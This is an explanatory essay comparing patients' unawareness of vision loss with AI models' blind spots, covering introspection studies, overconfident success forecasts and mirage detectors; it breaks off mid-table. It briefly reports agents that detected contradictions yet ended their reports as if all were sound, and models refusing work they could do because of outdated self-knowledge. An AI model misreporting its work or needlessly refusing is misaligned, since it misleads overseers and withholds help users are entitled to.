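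The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in *Consciousness Explained* (1991) that the brain can lack a representation of something without representing that it is missing. If no part of the brain expects information from the blind spot, the person notices no gap, and the brain does not need to invent anything to fill it. *What makes us conscious of our own agency?* describes his demonstration of how little people see away from the centre of their view. A person stares at a point on the wall, holds an unseen playing card out to one side and moves it slowly inwards. Most people cannot make out the card's colour and number until it is within 2 or 3 degrees of the point.

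Research on filling-in suggests that the brain sometimes invents the missing content. If someone stares at the middle of a large textured pattern, holes in its outer parts soon fade from view. When the pattern suddenly disappears, illusory patches of texture appear where the holes had been. Morgan, McEwan and Solomon (2007), in *The Lingering Effects of an Artificial Blind Spot*, found that these patches affected how well people judged the contrast of real textures, much as a faint real texture would. The effect carried over from one eye to the other, so it must arise in the brain, not the retina.

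Such holes may not work exactly like the natural blind spot. *Stronger perceptual filling-in of spatiotemporal information in the blind spot* found stronger filling-in there than in artificial gaps of the same size and distance from the centre of view. But the results are evidence against the idea that the brain merely ignores a gap. Dennett's distinction still holds, because filled-in stripes represent stripes and not the absence of information. If anything, they make the gap harder to notice.

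### How many patients fail to notice

Howard and Rowe reviewed research on how people adjust to losing part of their view in *Adaptation to poststroke visual field loss* (2018). The three studies they found that measured unawareness of the loss, led by Celesia, Baier and Rowe, had very different results.

| Study | Patients with field loss | Whom it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celesia and colleagues | 32 | Patients unaware of the loss | 62% |
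| Baier and colleagues | 54 | Patients who failed to recognise the loss | 19% |
| Rowe and colleagues | 479 | Patients who did not complain of field loss | 16% |

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference between the two studies. With 32 patients, the first study's result of 62% is compatible with a true rate of roughly 45% to 77%. The range for the second study is about 10% to 31%, so the two ranges do not overlap.

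Differences in what the researchers counted explain some of the variation, but not in an obvious way. People can know about a loss without complaining of it, so counting missing complaints should give a high rate. The study that did so found the lowest rate, probably because of the patients it included. They belonged to a larger group described in *Vision In Stroke cohort* (Rowe, Wright and colleagues, 2017). Hospital staff had referred the patients in this group because they suspected a visual problem, so the study probably missed patients who neither complained nor showed any difficulty. Half of the group had their first eye assessment at least 22 days after the stroke, by which time many could have discovered the loss. Even so, 10.6% of the patients with field loss had no visual complaint of any kind.

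The measured rate of anosognosia also depends on a study's cut-off. For paralysis, researchers often use a scale described in *Anosognosia for hemiplegia as a tripartite disconnection syndrome*. Patients score 0 if they mention the paralysis unprompted, 1 if they mention it only when asked about the limb, 2 if they admit it only after a demonstration, and 3 if they don't admit it even then. That study counted scores of 2 and 3 as anosognosia. Counting scores of 1 as well could have raised the rate for the same patients.

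Gainotti reports that published rates of unawareness of paralysis range from under 20% to over 50%, and cites a study in which the rate fell from 44% to 20% with time since the injury. The rates for people therefore depend on when and how patients are questioned, just as mirage rates depend on the judging rule and the wording of the request, so comparing a model's mirage rate with the 62% would tell us very little.

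### Rival explanations

In 1990 the neurologist David Levine argued that a loss of function produces no immediate feeling of loss, an idea that became known as the discovery theory. Someone who goes blind on the left does not see darkness there, just as nobody sees darkness behind their head. Patients have to infer the loss from evidence such as bumping into door frames, and those who are confused or have lost other sensations may never realize it.

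*Visual Field Test With Gaze Check Tasks* (Shibuki, Yokota and colleagues, 2021) describes a clear-headed 66-year-old man who had been blind on the left since a stroke 12 years earlier and did not notice it in daily life. He read about 150 books a year and saw 30 films in cinemas. When a test checked that he kept looking at a central point, he detected nothing on the left. Without this check, after some practice, he detected everything there and could even read small letters that people with normal sight mostly misread while looking at the central point. He had been moving his eyes towards the targets, and his everyday eye movements had evidently hidden the loss from him in the same way.

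Celesia and colleagues also attributed most of their cases to a failure to discover the loss, and only occasional ones to severe neglect or general cognitive impairment. The theory fits Anton syndrome less well, because a completely blind person encounters evidence of blindness all day. Levine answers that other deficits prevent the patient from concluding that they are blind, but the theory does not specify which deficits are enough.

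Comparator accounts propose that the monitoring itself is damaged. When a healthy person tries to raise an arm, the brain predicts the movement and compares the prediction with what happens. *The neurological implications of metacognition* (Hulbig, 2026) says that anosognosia may arise when this comparison fails to detect a mismatch. In another version, the brain no longer forms a proper intention to move the paralysed arm, so it predicts no movement and detects no mismatch when the arm stays still. These accounts explain unawareness of paralysis more easily than unawareness of blindness, because it is less clear what the brain would compare in blindness.

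Some evidence does point to damaged self-monitoring. In 2004 Anthony Marcel and colleagues studied 64 stroke patients with paralysis. The patients estimated how many words they could produce in a minute and how many digits they could repeat, then estimated again after trying. Patients with damage on the left side of the brain lowered their estimates after doing badly, while those with damage on the right adjusted less.

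Monitoring also seems to depend partly on the function being monitored. A study whose abstract appeared in Neuroscience News mapped the brain connections of 267 lesions, some in people who were aware of the resulting deficit and some in people who were not. It associated unawareness of vision loss with one network and unawareness of weakness with another, but also found associations common to both. These links do not show how a lesion causes unawareness. Damage near visual areas might impair monitoring, or it might make the loss harder to discover.

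Other researchers think patients deny a deficit because they cannot bear to know about it. *Case report of anosognosia for hemiplegia* describes how Weinstein and Kahn tested this by asking relatives what the patients had been like before the paralysis. They found that patients with anosognosia had more often coped by denial. But the relatives had already seen the patients deny their paralysis, which could have biased their memories. Several later questionnaire studies found no distinctive personality among patients with anosognosia.

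The motivational explanation also does not easily explain why some patients deny one disability and admit another. *Anosognosia for hemiplegia with preserved awareness of complete cortical blindness* describes a 51-year-old woman who realised almost at once that she was blind but not that she was paralysed. In other patients, stimulating the balance organs, for instance with cold water in the ear, has briefly removed the unawareness. Such stimulation should not remove a wish to avoid bad news. Still, some patients who deny their paralysis make remarks such as "My arm has a cold", which suggest that they know something is wrong.

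General mental impairment cannot be the whole explanation either. Unaware patients usually do no worse than others on standard tests, and the woman who recognised her blindness so quickly was probably not thoroughly confused. Denial probably has different causes in different patients. Failure to discover the blindness seems enough to explain many cases in hemianopia, whereas Anton syndrome probably also requires damage to monitoring or reasoning.

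### Judging that something is absent

Mazor (2025), in *Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model*, examines how healthy people conclude that something is missing. His example is a shopper looking for durian, a very strong-smelling fruit. The shopper smells none, sniffs a mandarin to check that his nose is working, and concludes that the shop has no durians. Because he can smell the mandarin, he can infer that he would have smelled a durian if there had been one.

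A simplified version of a detection model that Mazor discusses shows why this knowledge matters. Suppose an object is present half the time. A person notices it with probability d when it is there and never imagines it when it is not. If she notices nothing, then

probability that the object is absent = 1 / (2 − d)

With d = 0.9, she can be 91% sure that the object is absent. If a stroke makes her blind on the left, d falls to 0 on that side, and she should be only 50% sure that nothing is there when she notices nothing. But if she still assumes that d is 0.9, she will be 91% sure and wrong half the time. On this reading, a patient with unnoticed hemianopia reasons correctly from an outdated belief about her eyesight. This fits the discovery theory, because she needs other evidence to correct the belief.

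Mazor calls such beliefs a self-model, and they need not be conscious. In visual search experiments, people decide quickly that a red dot is absent from a group of blue dots, even on their first attempt, as if they expected it to stand out. But these beliefs can be wrong. A backwards N stands out among ordinary Ns, yet people are slow to decide that there isn't one.

People also judge some of their misses better than others. They are usually less confident when they say that a faint target is absent than when they say it is present, and they often cannot tell whether they have missed one. This difference shrinks or reverses when experimenters make targets hard to notice by distracting people instead of degrading the picture. Mazor suggests that people can monitor their own attention and take a lapse into account, but cannot monitor a loss of signal at an earlier stage.

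Some philosophers hold that people can perceive an absence directly. Anna Farennikova gives the example of returning to a café table and seeing at once that your laptop is gone. Mazor replies that if a waiter were blocking part of the table, the view would still differ from what you expected, but you would not conclude that the laptop was missing. You would take into account whether you could have seen it.

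### Comparing each condition with a model

Hemianopia is similar to having information erased from an input. When the relevant cortex is destroyed, a chair on the left and an empty floor may produce the same activity in the rest of the visual system, just as the checkerboard and the grey card became the same image when shrunk. The two are not exactly alike, because some visual information may bypass the damage. *The "Altitudinal Anton's Syndrome"* (Carota, Bianchini et al., 2013) describes a man who denied having lost the upper half of his view. He reacted faster to a stimulus in the lower half if an identical one appeared first in the blind half.

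Shibuki and colleagues' patient compensated for his loss by looking again, without knowing that he needed to. A model that routinely enlarges parts of an image could do the same. But the data-processing inequality already implies that one fixed look cannot reveal the loss, so the patients illustrate this but add no new prediction.

Neglect resembles a model's failure to use information it has, and the comparison suggests a test. The Milan patients named the missing buildings when they imagined a different viewpoint, and the patients who erased lines found more of those on the left. If a model has information about a detail but isn't using it, a change that adds no information about the detail should sometimes lead the model to report it. Highlighting part of an image or increasing the model's attention to an object has corrected some errors. Fu and colleagues also compared an encoder with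 the full model and showed that the encoder's output could contain the answer even when the full model failed to give it. But neglect consistently affects one side of space, and nothing suggests that models ignore information in the same pattern.

People with Anton syndrome, like models producing a mirage, give confident descriptions without the visual information they need. Zukić and colleagues cite Anton's suggestion that the damage cuts the visual areas off from the language areas, which then make up a response. This is similar to the proposal that a model without an image answers as if it had received a typical one. But in Anton syndrome light still reaches the patient's eyes and the loss occurs in the brain, while in a mirage nobody gave the model an image. Instructing a model to decline to answer can also prevent many mirages, whereas the man described by Zukić and colleagues still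 showed signs of the syndrome when he left hospital.

Some comparisons with human disorders only give a model's behavior a name. *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* (2026) describes AI agents that detected contradictions in their material but ended their reports as if everything were sound. The paper compares this with anosodiaphoria, in which patients acknowledge a disability but seem indifferent to it. It explicitly does not claim that the models have brain lesions or feelings. The term distinguishes failing to detect a problem from failing to act on it, but it does not explain why the agents behaved this way or predict when they will do it again.

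Ehinger and colleagues tentatively suggest that filled-in content seems trustworthy because it contains no unexpected detail. If they are right, out-of-distribution detectors that use likelihood scores have a similar bias, since they rate flat images and smoothed recordings as especially normal. These detectors might therefore rate a photo as more normal after software has replaced part of it with a smooth, plausible filling. Researchers could test this by scoring the same photos before and after the replacement. Detectors that measure distances between representations might behave differently, because they do not share this bias toward simple inputs.

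Mazor's account also implies that a detector that scores how unusual an input looks cannot distinguish a label with no decimal point from one whose decimal point the encoder lost, because the score doesn't measure how often the encoder preserves decimal points. A system would need something like the shopper's mandarin, such as a label with a known decimal point that goes through the same processing.

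In *Anosognosia in LLMs*, Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026) tested a prediction taken directly from clinical work. They asked four open models, in versions with 16, 8 and 4 bits per number, whether they were quantized (stored with less precise numbers to save memory) or had an anomaly. The 8-bit versions answered much like the 16-bit originals. Some 4-bit versions answered differently, but with no consistent pattern.

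Some patients with anosognosia become aware of their paralysis when they watch a video of themselves. The researchers therefore showed each model text it had written and asked again, but this did not help, probably because the text contained hardly any trace of the quantization, whereas a video of a paralysed arm clearly shows the paralysis. Probes given the text identified which version had written it less than 40% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Probes given the models' hidden states did so almost perfectly in many layers.

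Izawa and colleagues trained the models to report their precision from these internal traces, but the skill did not carry over to quantization methods that were not in the training. The untrained models' failure is also weaker evidence of anosognosia than the title suggests, because the 8-bit versions produced text almost indistinguishable from the originals' and so may have had little impairment to notice.

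Quantization resembles a brain injury in that it changes a system that already works, but most of the gaps in this field are present from the start. A stroke patient once saw normally and may keep relying on that experience, which is how a belief about d becomes outdated. A model whose encoder has always dropped fine detail has no earlier perception to mistake for its present one. It may have learned from human writing how people describe images, which is a different source of error. Patients can also discover a loss over weeks of bumping into things, while a model with fixed weights usually cannot.

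A stroke can also damage perception and monitoring at once, so a patient's unawareness may not follow from the loss of vision alone. In a model, by contrast, an encoder can discard a decimal point while every later part works as designed. Neglect makes the difference clearer. Healthy people seem able to monitor lapses of attention, yet Gainotti concludes that patients are unaware of neglect even more often than of paralysis. He compared only seven studies of neglect with 15 of paralysis, and their methods varied. If he is right, the reason may be that the damage affects the attention patients would need to notice the problem. A model can ignore a detail without any such damage, because it may never have learned to monitor for such errors.

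Patients' and models' claims to see also need different interpretations. When a blind patient describes a room, doctors can reasonably ask whether he is imagining it, hallucinating or making up an answer. Zukić and colleagues suspected that their patient also had visual hallucinations, because he sometimes became agitated and talked to himself. When a model writes "I can see a fracture", its training on reports that contain such sentences is enough to explain the words. Their fluency is not evidence that the model experiences an image or anything else.

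## Whether a model can know its own blind spots

Most people who know about the blind spots in their eyes learned about them from a book or a demonstration. They still don't notice the gap, but they can take it into account. A language model could know about its gaps in the same way. If it has learned that it reads text as tokens, or that it receives only one video frame per second, it can use that fact when answering a question, without needing to detect anything unusual in the input.

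### From a general fact to a letter count

A model asked how many r's there are in "strawberry" first has to recognise that the answer depends on individual letters. This question makes that obvious, but a request for a username of exactly eight characters does not. *Enhancing LLM Character-Level Manipulation via Divide and Conquer* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, when told to insert an "a" after every "e" in "intelligence", wrote "intellaigenca" instead of "intealligeancea".

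The model then has to apply the general fact to itself. It may be able to explain tokenization and still answer a question about spelling as a person would, because people who can see the letters wrote most of its training text.

Next, the model has to choose a safer method, such as writing out the letters one by one or running a short program. In *Enhancing LLM Character-Level Manipulation via Divide and Conquer*, Gemma2-9B spelled 97.4% of 814 single-token words correctly, but when asked directly whether a word contained a certain letter, it often reported letters that weren't there. A method that is safe for one task may not be safe for a similar one, and Hiraoka and Inui caution that skill at spelling words out may not extend to spelling them backwards or inserting letters. A user who demands only a number can also prevent the model from using the safer method, unless it can reason before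 it answers.

Finally, the model has to carry out the method and base its answer on the result. The voice model that spelled "seventeen" correctly but kept answering "three" failed at this step. Small failure rates add up across the steps. If a model recognises 95% of letter questions, tries spelling in 90% of those, spells correctly 97% of the time and counts correctly 98% of the time, it completes every step for only 81% of questions, though it may still guess some of the others correctly.

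The same approach works for video. A model that knows its frame rate can answer a question about whether a warning light flashed by saying that no frame shows a flash, but that a short one could have fallen between frames. It would have to add this caution whether or not the light had flashed.

### Where the knowledge could come from

A model can learn about its blind spots partly from text about language models, including the many explanations of tokenization on the web and the limits that developers publish. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model may correctly call itself a transformer because it was trained to do so, without inspecting its own structure. Such text can teach a model how it receives input, but usually not how often it makes a particular mistake.

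A model can learn about its blind spots from feedback on its own errors. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that says it is bad at three-digit multiplication. If the model has received many corrections on such problems, it could have inferred this from them, and another model with the same record could reach the same conclusion.

The remaining possibility is privileged access, a way of learning about one's own states that outsiders do not have. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) compares it to hunger, which people can feel without observing their own behaviour. A model with privileged access might detect that it knows a word's spelling poorly, or that its hidden states contain a detail that its answer doesn't reflect. It could not detect a decimal point that was erased when the image was shrunk. A model can learn about that kind of loss only from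 outside evidence, such as text or feedback.

### Evidence for privileged access

Binder and colleagues tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. They asked Llama 3.1 70B to predict features of its reply to a given request, such as the second character, without first reasoning in writing, and compared the prediction with its actual reply. They trained Llama on examples of its own behaviour and GPT-4o on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour.

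On new sets of requests, Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o, so the advantage did not come from one model being better at prediction overall. More examples did not close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35%.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o to imitate 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This changed GPT-4o's behaviour on other requests too. They did not train it again to predict itself. Its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

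Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may predict its own behavior by simulating its answer internally. To predict the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount", it might work out that it would write "Fuji" and then pick the "u". This would explain why models could not predict the length of a long reply or the sentiment of a film review they would write. Llama was also no better than GPT-4o at predicting whether Llama would change an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" (74.5% correct, compared with 76.5% for GPT-4o).

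Self-simulation would not help much with blind spots. A model that receives a checkerboard as a plain grey square could correctly predict that it would call the picture a grey card, but this would not reveal that the description was wrong.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, found no privileged access in 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. They measured which of two similar sentences, S₁ and S₂, a model favoured by comparing the probabilities it gave them:

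log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

The researchers then asked the model which sentence was better English. If the model had access to its own probabilities, its replies should have matched them better than they matched the probabilities of a near-identical model, such as one trained from a different random starting point. The replies did not match its own probabilities any better, and a simpler test about predicting the next word gave the same result. The correlation between a model's replies about grammar and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25.

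Both studies may be right, because Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict themselves and Song and colleagues did not. Song and colleagues also object that the earlier study did not control for how similar the models were. Llama may predict its own behavior better than GPT-4o does simply because GPT-4o is a different kind of model.

A similar dispute concerns temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. One study reported that a model could identify its own temperature after writing a sentence, but very strange wording suggests a high temperature to any reader. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) describes a test in which other models judged the temperature from the same prompt and sentence. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), models were no better at judging their own temperature than that of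 other models.

Jack Lindsey at Anthropic tried a more direct method, changing Claude's hidden states by adding numbers that represented a concept. Claude sometimes reported that something had been added. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) repeated the experiment with open models and added cases in which only the prompt was unusual, such as a prompt telling the model it was obsessed with a topic. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported these cases as changes to their hidden states. When asked to choose between a changed prompt, changed hidden states and no change, Llama did little better than chance.

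Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may detect that something is odd without identifying a change to their internal states. If so, the ability resembles an out-of-distribution detector and, like one, would miss the lost decimal point. They also re-examined tests in which models predicted labels computed from their hidden states. Simple classifiers that received only the input did about as well, so those tests did not require privileged access.

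For blind spots, the most useful thing a model could predict is whether its answer will be right. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict whether Llama would answer exam questions correctly. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. But Llama answers about 78% of such questions correctly, so always predicting success would have scored about the same. These two figures are therefore weak evidence against self-knowledge.

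Another of their results makes a better case for feedback. They trained the smaller Qwen3-8B on the records of eight models, and it predicted Gemma3-27B's correct answers with an AUROC of 87%, compared with 81% when it trained on Gemma's record alone. Models apparently find many of the same questions difficult, so a model can learn a lot about its likely errors from other models' mistakes.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence for privileged access as mixed. The positive results mostly concern short answers that a model could simulate, and none shows that a model can detect information missing from its input.

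### Questions about a model's own inputs and outputs

The Situational Awareness Dataset, which Laine and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests what models know about themselves and their circumstances. Binder and colleagues used it to test whether training models to predict their own behavior had taught them anything more general. The models improved on Predict Tokens, a task that resembles the training questions, but not consistently on the others. Learning to predict a few properties of its output evidently does not give a model broad knowledge of how it works.

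Tan, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Can I understand what I create?*, tested whether models could count the words in their own writing. They asked GPT-4 for 100 paragraphs of set lengths and then, in separate sessions, asked how many words each contained. Its count matched the requested length in only 3% of cases. The paragraphs may not have had the requested lengths, so the result does not show how often GPT-4 miscounted.

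A test with cameras is closer to the problem of missing inputs. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) reports that models often responded that a partial camera view of a driving scene was enough to answer a question, even though adding the withheld views changed their answer. A model that learns one camera does not cover the whole road still has to determine when the uncovered part matters.

### Forecasting success before starting

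Researchers can test a model's general self-knowledge by asking it to estimate its chance of success before it attempts a task. These tests mostly involve programming and mathematics rather than perception, but they show how well models predict which tasks they can do.

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra chose 100 conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling, and the researchers kept 87 after removing unsuitable ones. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) had models read the code for 100 software tasks and estimate the chance of success before any work began. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) asked models for forecasts on 100 command-line tasks from the task descriptions alone.

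| Model | Tasks | Average forecast | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | Open conjectures | 62% | 10% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Software changes | 99% | 22% |
| GLM-5.2 | Command-line tasks | about 86% | 73% |
| Tmax-9B | Command-line tasks | about 77% | 55% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Command-line tasks | about 80% | 42% |

All five models were overconfident. On the command-line tasks, their success rates differed by 31 percentage points, but their average forecasts differed by only about nine. The forecasts may have reflected how hard the tasks looked more than how capable each model was. For one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both forecast an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

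An overconfident forecast can still be useful for ranking tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra solved four of the 17 conjectures it gave itself at least a 75% chance of solving, compared with five of the other 70. Its forecasts separated solved from unsolved conjectures with an AUROC of 71%, a rough estimate because it solved only nine. Khaitan and colleagues could not test how well the model recognises problems it is unlikely to solve, because it had picked only problems it thought it could probably solve.

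*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that most models tested on 1,140 Python tasks were also overconfident but had some ability to rank the tasks. Newer Claude models made better forecasts than older ones, but Llama and GPT models showed no such trend. The way researchers ask may matter too. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that models' ratings of their own skill, based on a description of a task, were comparatively unreliable predictors of success.

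Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained an agent on its own results. The agent, based on Qwen2.5-7B, did simulated household tasks and stated its confidence at each step. Apart from some extra terms, the reward for each confidence statement was

1 − (c − Y)²

where c is the stated confidence and Y is 1 if the attempt eventually succeeds and 0 if it fails. If the true chance of success is 30%, stating 30% earns 0.79 on average, while stating 90% earns 0.43. The agent therefore does best by stating the true probability.

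After training, the average gap between the agent's confidence and its success fell from 42 percentage points to under 12. Hathidara then tested separately whether the agent could tell tasks it would solve from tasks it would fail, and successful attempts at the same task from failed ones. The agent could recognise from the first step which tasks it was likely to fail. It was much worse at telling successful attempts from failed ones, although a similar agent playing text-based games showed some early signs of this ability.

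This is like the difference between knowing that you misread small print and noticing that you have misread a particular label. But attempts at the same task can also fail because of a chance choice later on, which nobody could foresee at the start, so the result does not show that the agent missed a warning sign it could have used.

### Facts that have gone out of date

A model learns mostly from text people wrote before its release, so much of what it has read about language models describes older ones. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* found that small changes to a tokenizer, including those between models from the same family, can alter how it splits even simple sentences. A model that has memorised how an older tokenizer splits a word may confidently give the wrong split for its own, though it would still be right that it reads tokens.

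Outdated facts about its own inputs can make a model too cautious. Claude 4.7 and later models, for example, receive about three times as many pixels of a 4K screenshot as earlier Claude models. A newer model that relied on the old limit might refuse to read small print it could read. A model that expected full-size images would overestimate what it could read if a developer had chosen the low-detail setting. Developers can reduce both errors by including the current image size or frame rate with each request.

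Old reports about errors cause the same problem. Conde and colleagues trained GPT-4o further, which cut its error rate in counting r's from 15% to 0.7%. But the model had still been trained on older text about language models' failures with letters, so it could have gone on describing a weakness it had mostly lost.

### When a general warning leads to needless refusals

If GPT-4o had refused to count letters because of that 15% error rate, it would have avoided 150 wrong answers for every 1,000 words but withheld 850 correct ones. After the further training, refusing would have avoided only seven wrong answers and withheld 993 correct ones. Spelling each word out first would take only a few extra tokens, so a general warning is most useful when it leads the model to use a safer method. When no such method is available, the model has to decide which questions to decline.

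Kaddour and colleagues tested whether generally encouraging models to doubt helps with that decision. They asked models to look for bugs in proposed software changes before estimating whether the changes worked. GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence fell by 12 percentage points on changes that failed and by 11 on changes that worked, so the instruction made it less overconfident but no better at identifying the failures. Adjusting its original estimates to match past results improved calibration much more.

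Gemini 3 Pro lowered its confidence by 18 points on changes that failed and by 5 on changes that worked, and Claude Opus 4.5 lowered its confidence by 16 and 8 points, respectively. This suggests that looking for bugs gave them some evidence about the particular change, although with only 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance.

Barkan and colleagues showed that extra caution can help a model even if it gets no better at telling which tasks it can solve. They offered models a series of nine programming contracts, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. They chose tasks so that each model could solve about half of them, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. As Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned the results of its earlier contracts, it went from accepting most offers to accepting about half, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many contracts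 and made almost no profit.

Sonnet could already tell solvable tasks from unsolvable ones better than chance, and this ability had not improved. Greater caution led it to decline more of the tasks it rated as doubtful. Declining half of the contracts at random would still have earned nothing on average. For the clinic's medicine labels, a model that heeded a general warning could only decline at random.

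## Finding blind spots with outside evidence

To find the 100 misread medicine labels, the clinic needs evidence that doesn't come from the shrunken scans. It could run each label through a different encoder, check the original scan, find out what happened to the patients, or test the scanner with a label whose dose the clinic already knows.

### A second view of the same input

Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) built a mirage detector in *Detect Before You Leap* that gives a separate encoder the same image and question that the model receives. The encoder is a large CLIP-family model used without further training. The detector uses the encoder's output to classify the image as related to the question, unrelated to it or blank, and the user gets an answer only if the image is related.

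The encoder has 32 layers. At each one, the detector measures the cosine similarity between every patch of the image and the question, and averages the ten most similar patches. In the tests, this average started at about 0.12. It rose to about 0.20 in the later layers if the image fitted the question, and stayed below 0.14 if it didn't. The detector then computes

score = 0.50 × final similarity + 0.25 × late average + 0.15 × (late average − early average) + 0.10 × slope

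where the final similarity compares the whole picture with the question, and the slope is the trend across all layers. Subtracting the early average should remove any resemblance that is there from the start, such as that of any X-ray to any question about X-rays. Suppose the final similarity is 0.27 for the right image and 0.15 for a wrong one, with late averages of 0.20 and 0.13 and an early average of 0.12 for both. Leaving out the slope, the scores are 0.197 and 0.109, and a threshold between them separates the two images.

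The test had 19,004 records from ten sets of questions. Each question came with the right image, a wrong image from the same set, a wrong image from another set, and a black image. On their own, the 14 models had mirage rates of 57.3% to 75.0%. With the detector, the rate was 7.5%. The detector classified 83.5% of the records correctly.

These rates are shares of all records, including those with the right image. Three quarters of the records had an invalid image, so a rate of 75% means the model answered every invalid input. The detector's rate of 7.5% means it let through one invalid input in ten. The models' own rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because the prompt told them to answer directly without explanation. Ahmed and colleagues found that such an instruction alone doubled one model's mirage rate.

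A fairer comparison is with models that the researchers asked to classify the image before answering. The table shows the published figures converted to shares of invalid and valid inputs. The last column is an upper limit, because in some of the remaining errors the models confused unrelated images with blank ones.

| Method | Invalid inputs accepted | Valid inputs rejected, at most |
|---|---|---|
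| CLIP detector alone | 10% | 36% |
| Detector combined with Qwen2.5-VL-72B's verdict | 9% | 21% |
| Asking Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 13% | 6% |
| Asking Claude Opus 4.8 | 15% | 3% |
| Asking GPT-5.4 | 24% | 2% |

For strong models, asking the model about the input first removed most mirages and lost far fewer valid answers than the detector did. The detector helps weak models more. Gemma3-4B, for example, still accepted 81% of invalid inputs when asked about them.

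The final similarity from a different encoder, SigLIP, separated valid from invalid inputs slightly better than the full CLIP score (AUROC of 91% against 88%), so tracking the layers may not be the important part. A probe of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's hidden states also did better than the CLIP score, but outsiders cannot run such a probe on a closed model. Measuring how much 11 sampled answers from the same model varied gave only 61%, as one would expect if every answer starts from the same inadequate evidence.

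The detector did no better than chance on wrong chest X-rays from the ReXVQA test, where its AUROC was 49.7%. It also examines only the first frame of a video. Because it measures relevance, it would accept a medicine label with a lost decimal point, since the label is still relevant to a question about the dose.

A second encoder doesn't help detect a gap it shares with the first. If f₁(x₁) = f₁(x₂) and f₂(x₁) = f₂(x₂), any alarm computed from the two encoders' outputs is the same for x₁ and x₂. Suppose each of two encoders loses the decimal point on 20 of the clinic's 100 low-dose labels. If the losses are independent, both encoders will miss it on about four labels and they will disagree on about 32, which the clinic can check by hand. If a shared resizing step causes the losses, both miss it on the same 20 labels and never disagree. The clinic might then trust those 20 wrong doses more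 than a single reading, because the encoders agree.

Many open models use CLIP encoders, so a detector based on CLIP may miss the same details they do. Tong and colleagues needed DINOv2 to find CLIP-blind pairs. A running system has only one new picture, but it could search a stored collection for pictures that CLIP rates as nearly identical to the new one and DINOv2 does not. A match would be a sign that CLIP may have lost some detail, but it wouldn't show whether the loss affects the answer.

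### Looking again at the original

If the original file still exists, the system can go back to it. For example, the software can cut a 4K screenshot into nine pieces and send each one to an older Claude model at full size, rather than shrinking the whole image. Small print then stays legible, but the model has about seven times as many pixels to process.

A model can check the letters in a word by spelling it out or by running a program. To spell "strawberry", the model must have learned which letters its tokens contain. To count the r's with a program, it only has to copy the word into the code, because the tokenizer turns the copied tokens back into exact characters before the program runs. The count is then right even if the model never learned the spelling. Glitch tokens are an exception, since a model may fail to copy them.

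Examining an input again with a suitable tool can help a lot. For example, GPT-4o recognised many of the shapes hidden in moving specks after conventional software had drawn their edges.

The main objection is that someone must know what to look for. Upadhyay and colleagues knew to write software that detects changes in motion because they had hidden the shapes in the motion. In *SemVink*, models recognised hidden shapes only after researchers shrank the pictures, so enlarging them, as one would for small print, would have been the wrong choice. For some properties, no simple tool exists. No single pixel shows whether a player can cut down a tree in a video game, and the spelling of "read" does not show whether it rhymes with "bead".

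A tool can give the model missing detail in a form it can use without recognising that detail itself, much as a person can hold small print closer without knowing what it says. This works only if something prompts the second look. The clinic's model is 90% confident about every label, so a rule to enlarge doubtful scans would apply to all of them or none. A rule to enlarge the dose on every label would correct the errors and require 1,000 extra looks, but someone would first have to discover that the errors are in the doses.

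A second look also cannot recover what the original file never contained, such as the label on the back of the photographed bottle.

### Rewards that differ when percepts do not

Outcomes can reveal a blind spot that nobody has thought of. McCallum's *Reinforcement Learning with Selective Perception and Hidden State*, from the 1990s, described how an agent could find one from its rewards alone. His agents learned to move through mazes but could sense only whether there was a wall immediately to the north, east, south or west. In one M-shaped maze, three squares looked the same to the agent, but it had to go south from the middle one and north from the other two.

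The agent starts with one internal state for each percept. It records how much reward follows each visit to a state, counting distant rewards less, and keeps separate records for each action and for each state it might have come from. For each record it computes a confidence interval:

average ± t × s / √n

where n is the number of visits, s is the standard deviation of the rewards and t sets the level of confidence. If the intervals for two origins do not overlap, the agent splits the state in two. McCallum calls the new distinction "utile" because it helps to predict reward.

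Suppose an agent always goes south from a certain percept and has arrived there 20 times from each of two corridors.

| Arrived from | Average reward | Standard deviation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left corridor | 8 | 2 | 7.1 to 8.9 |
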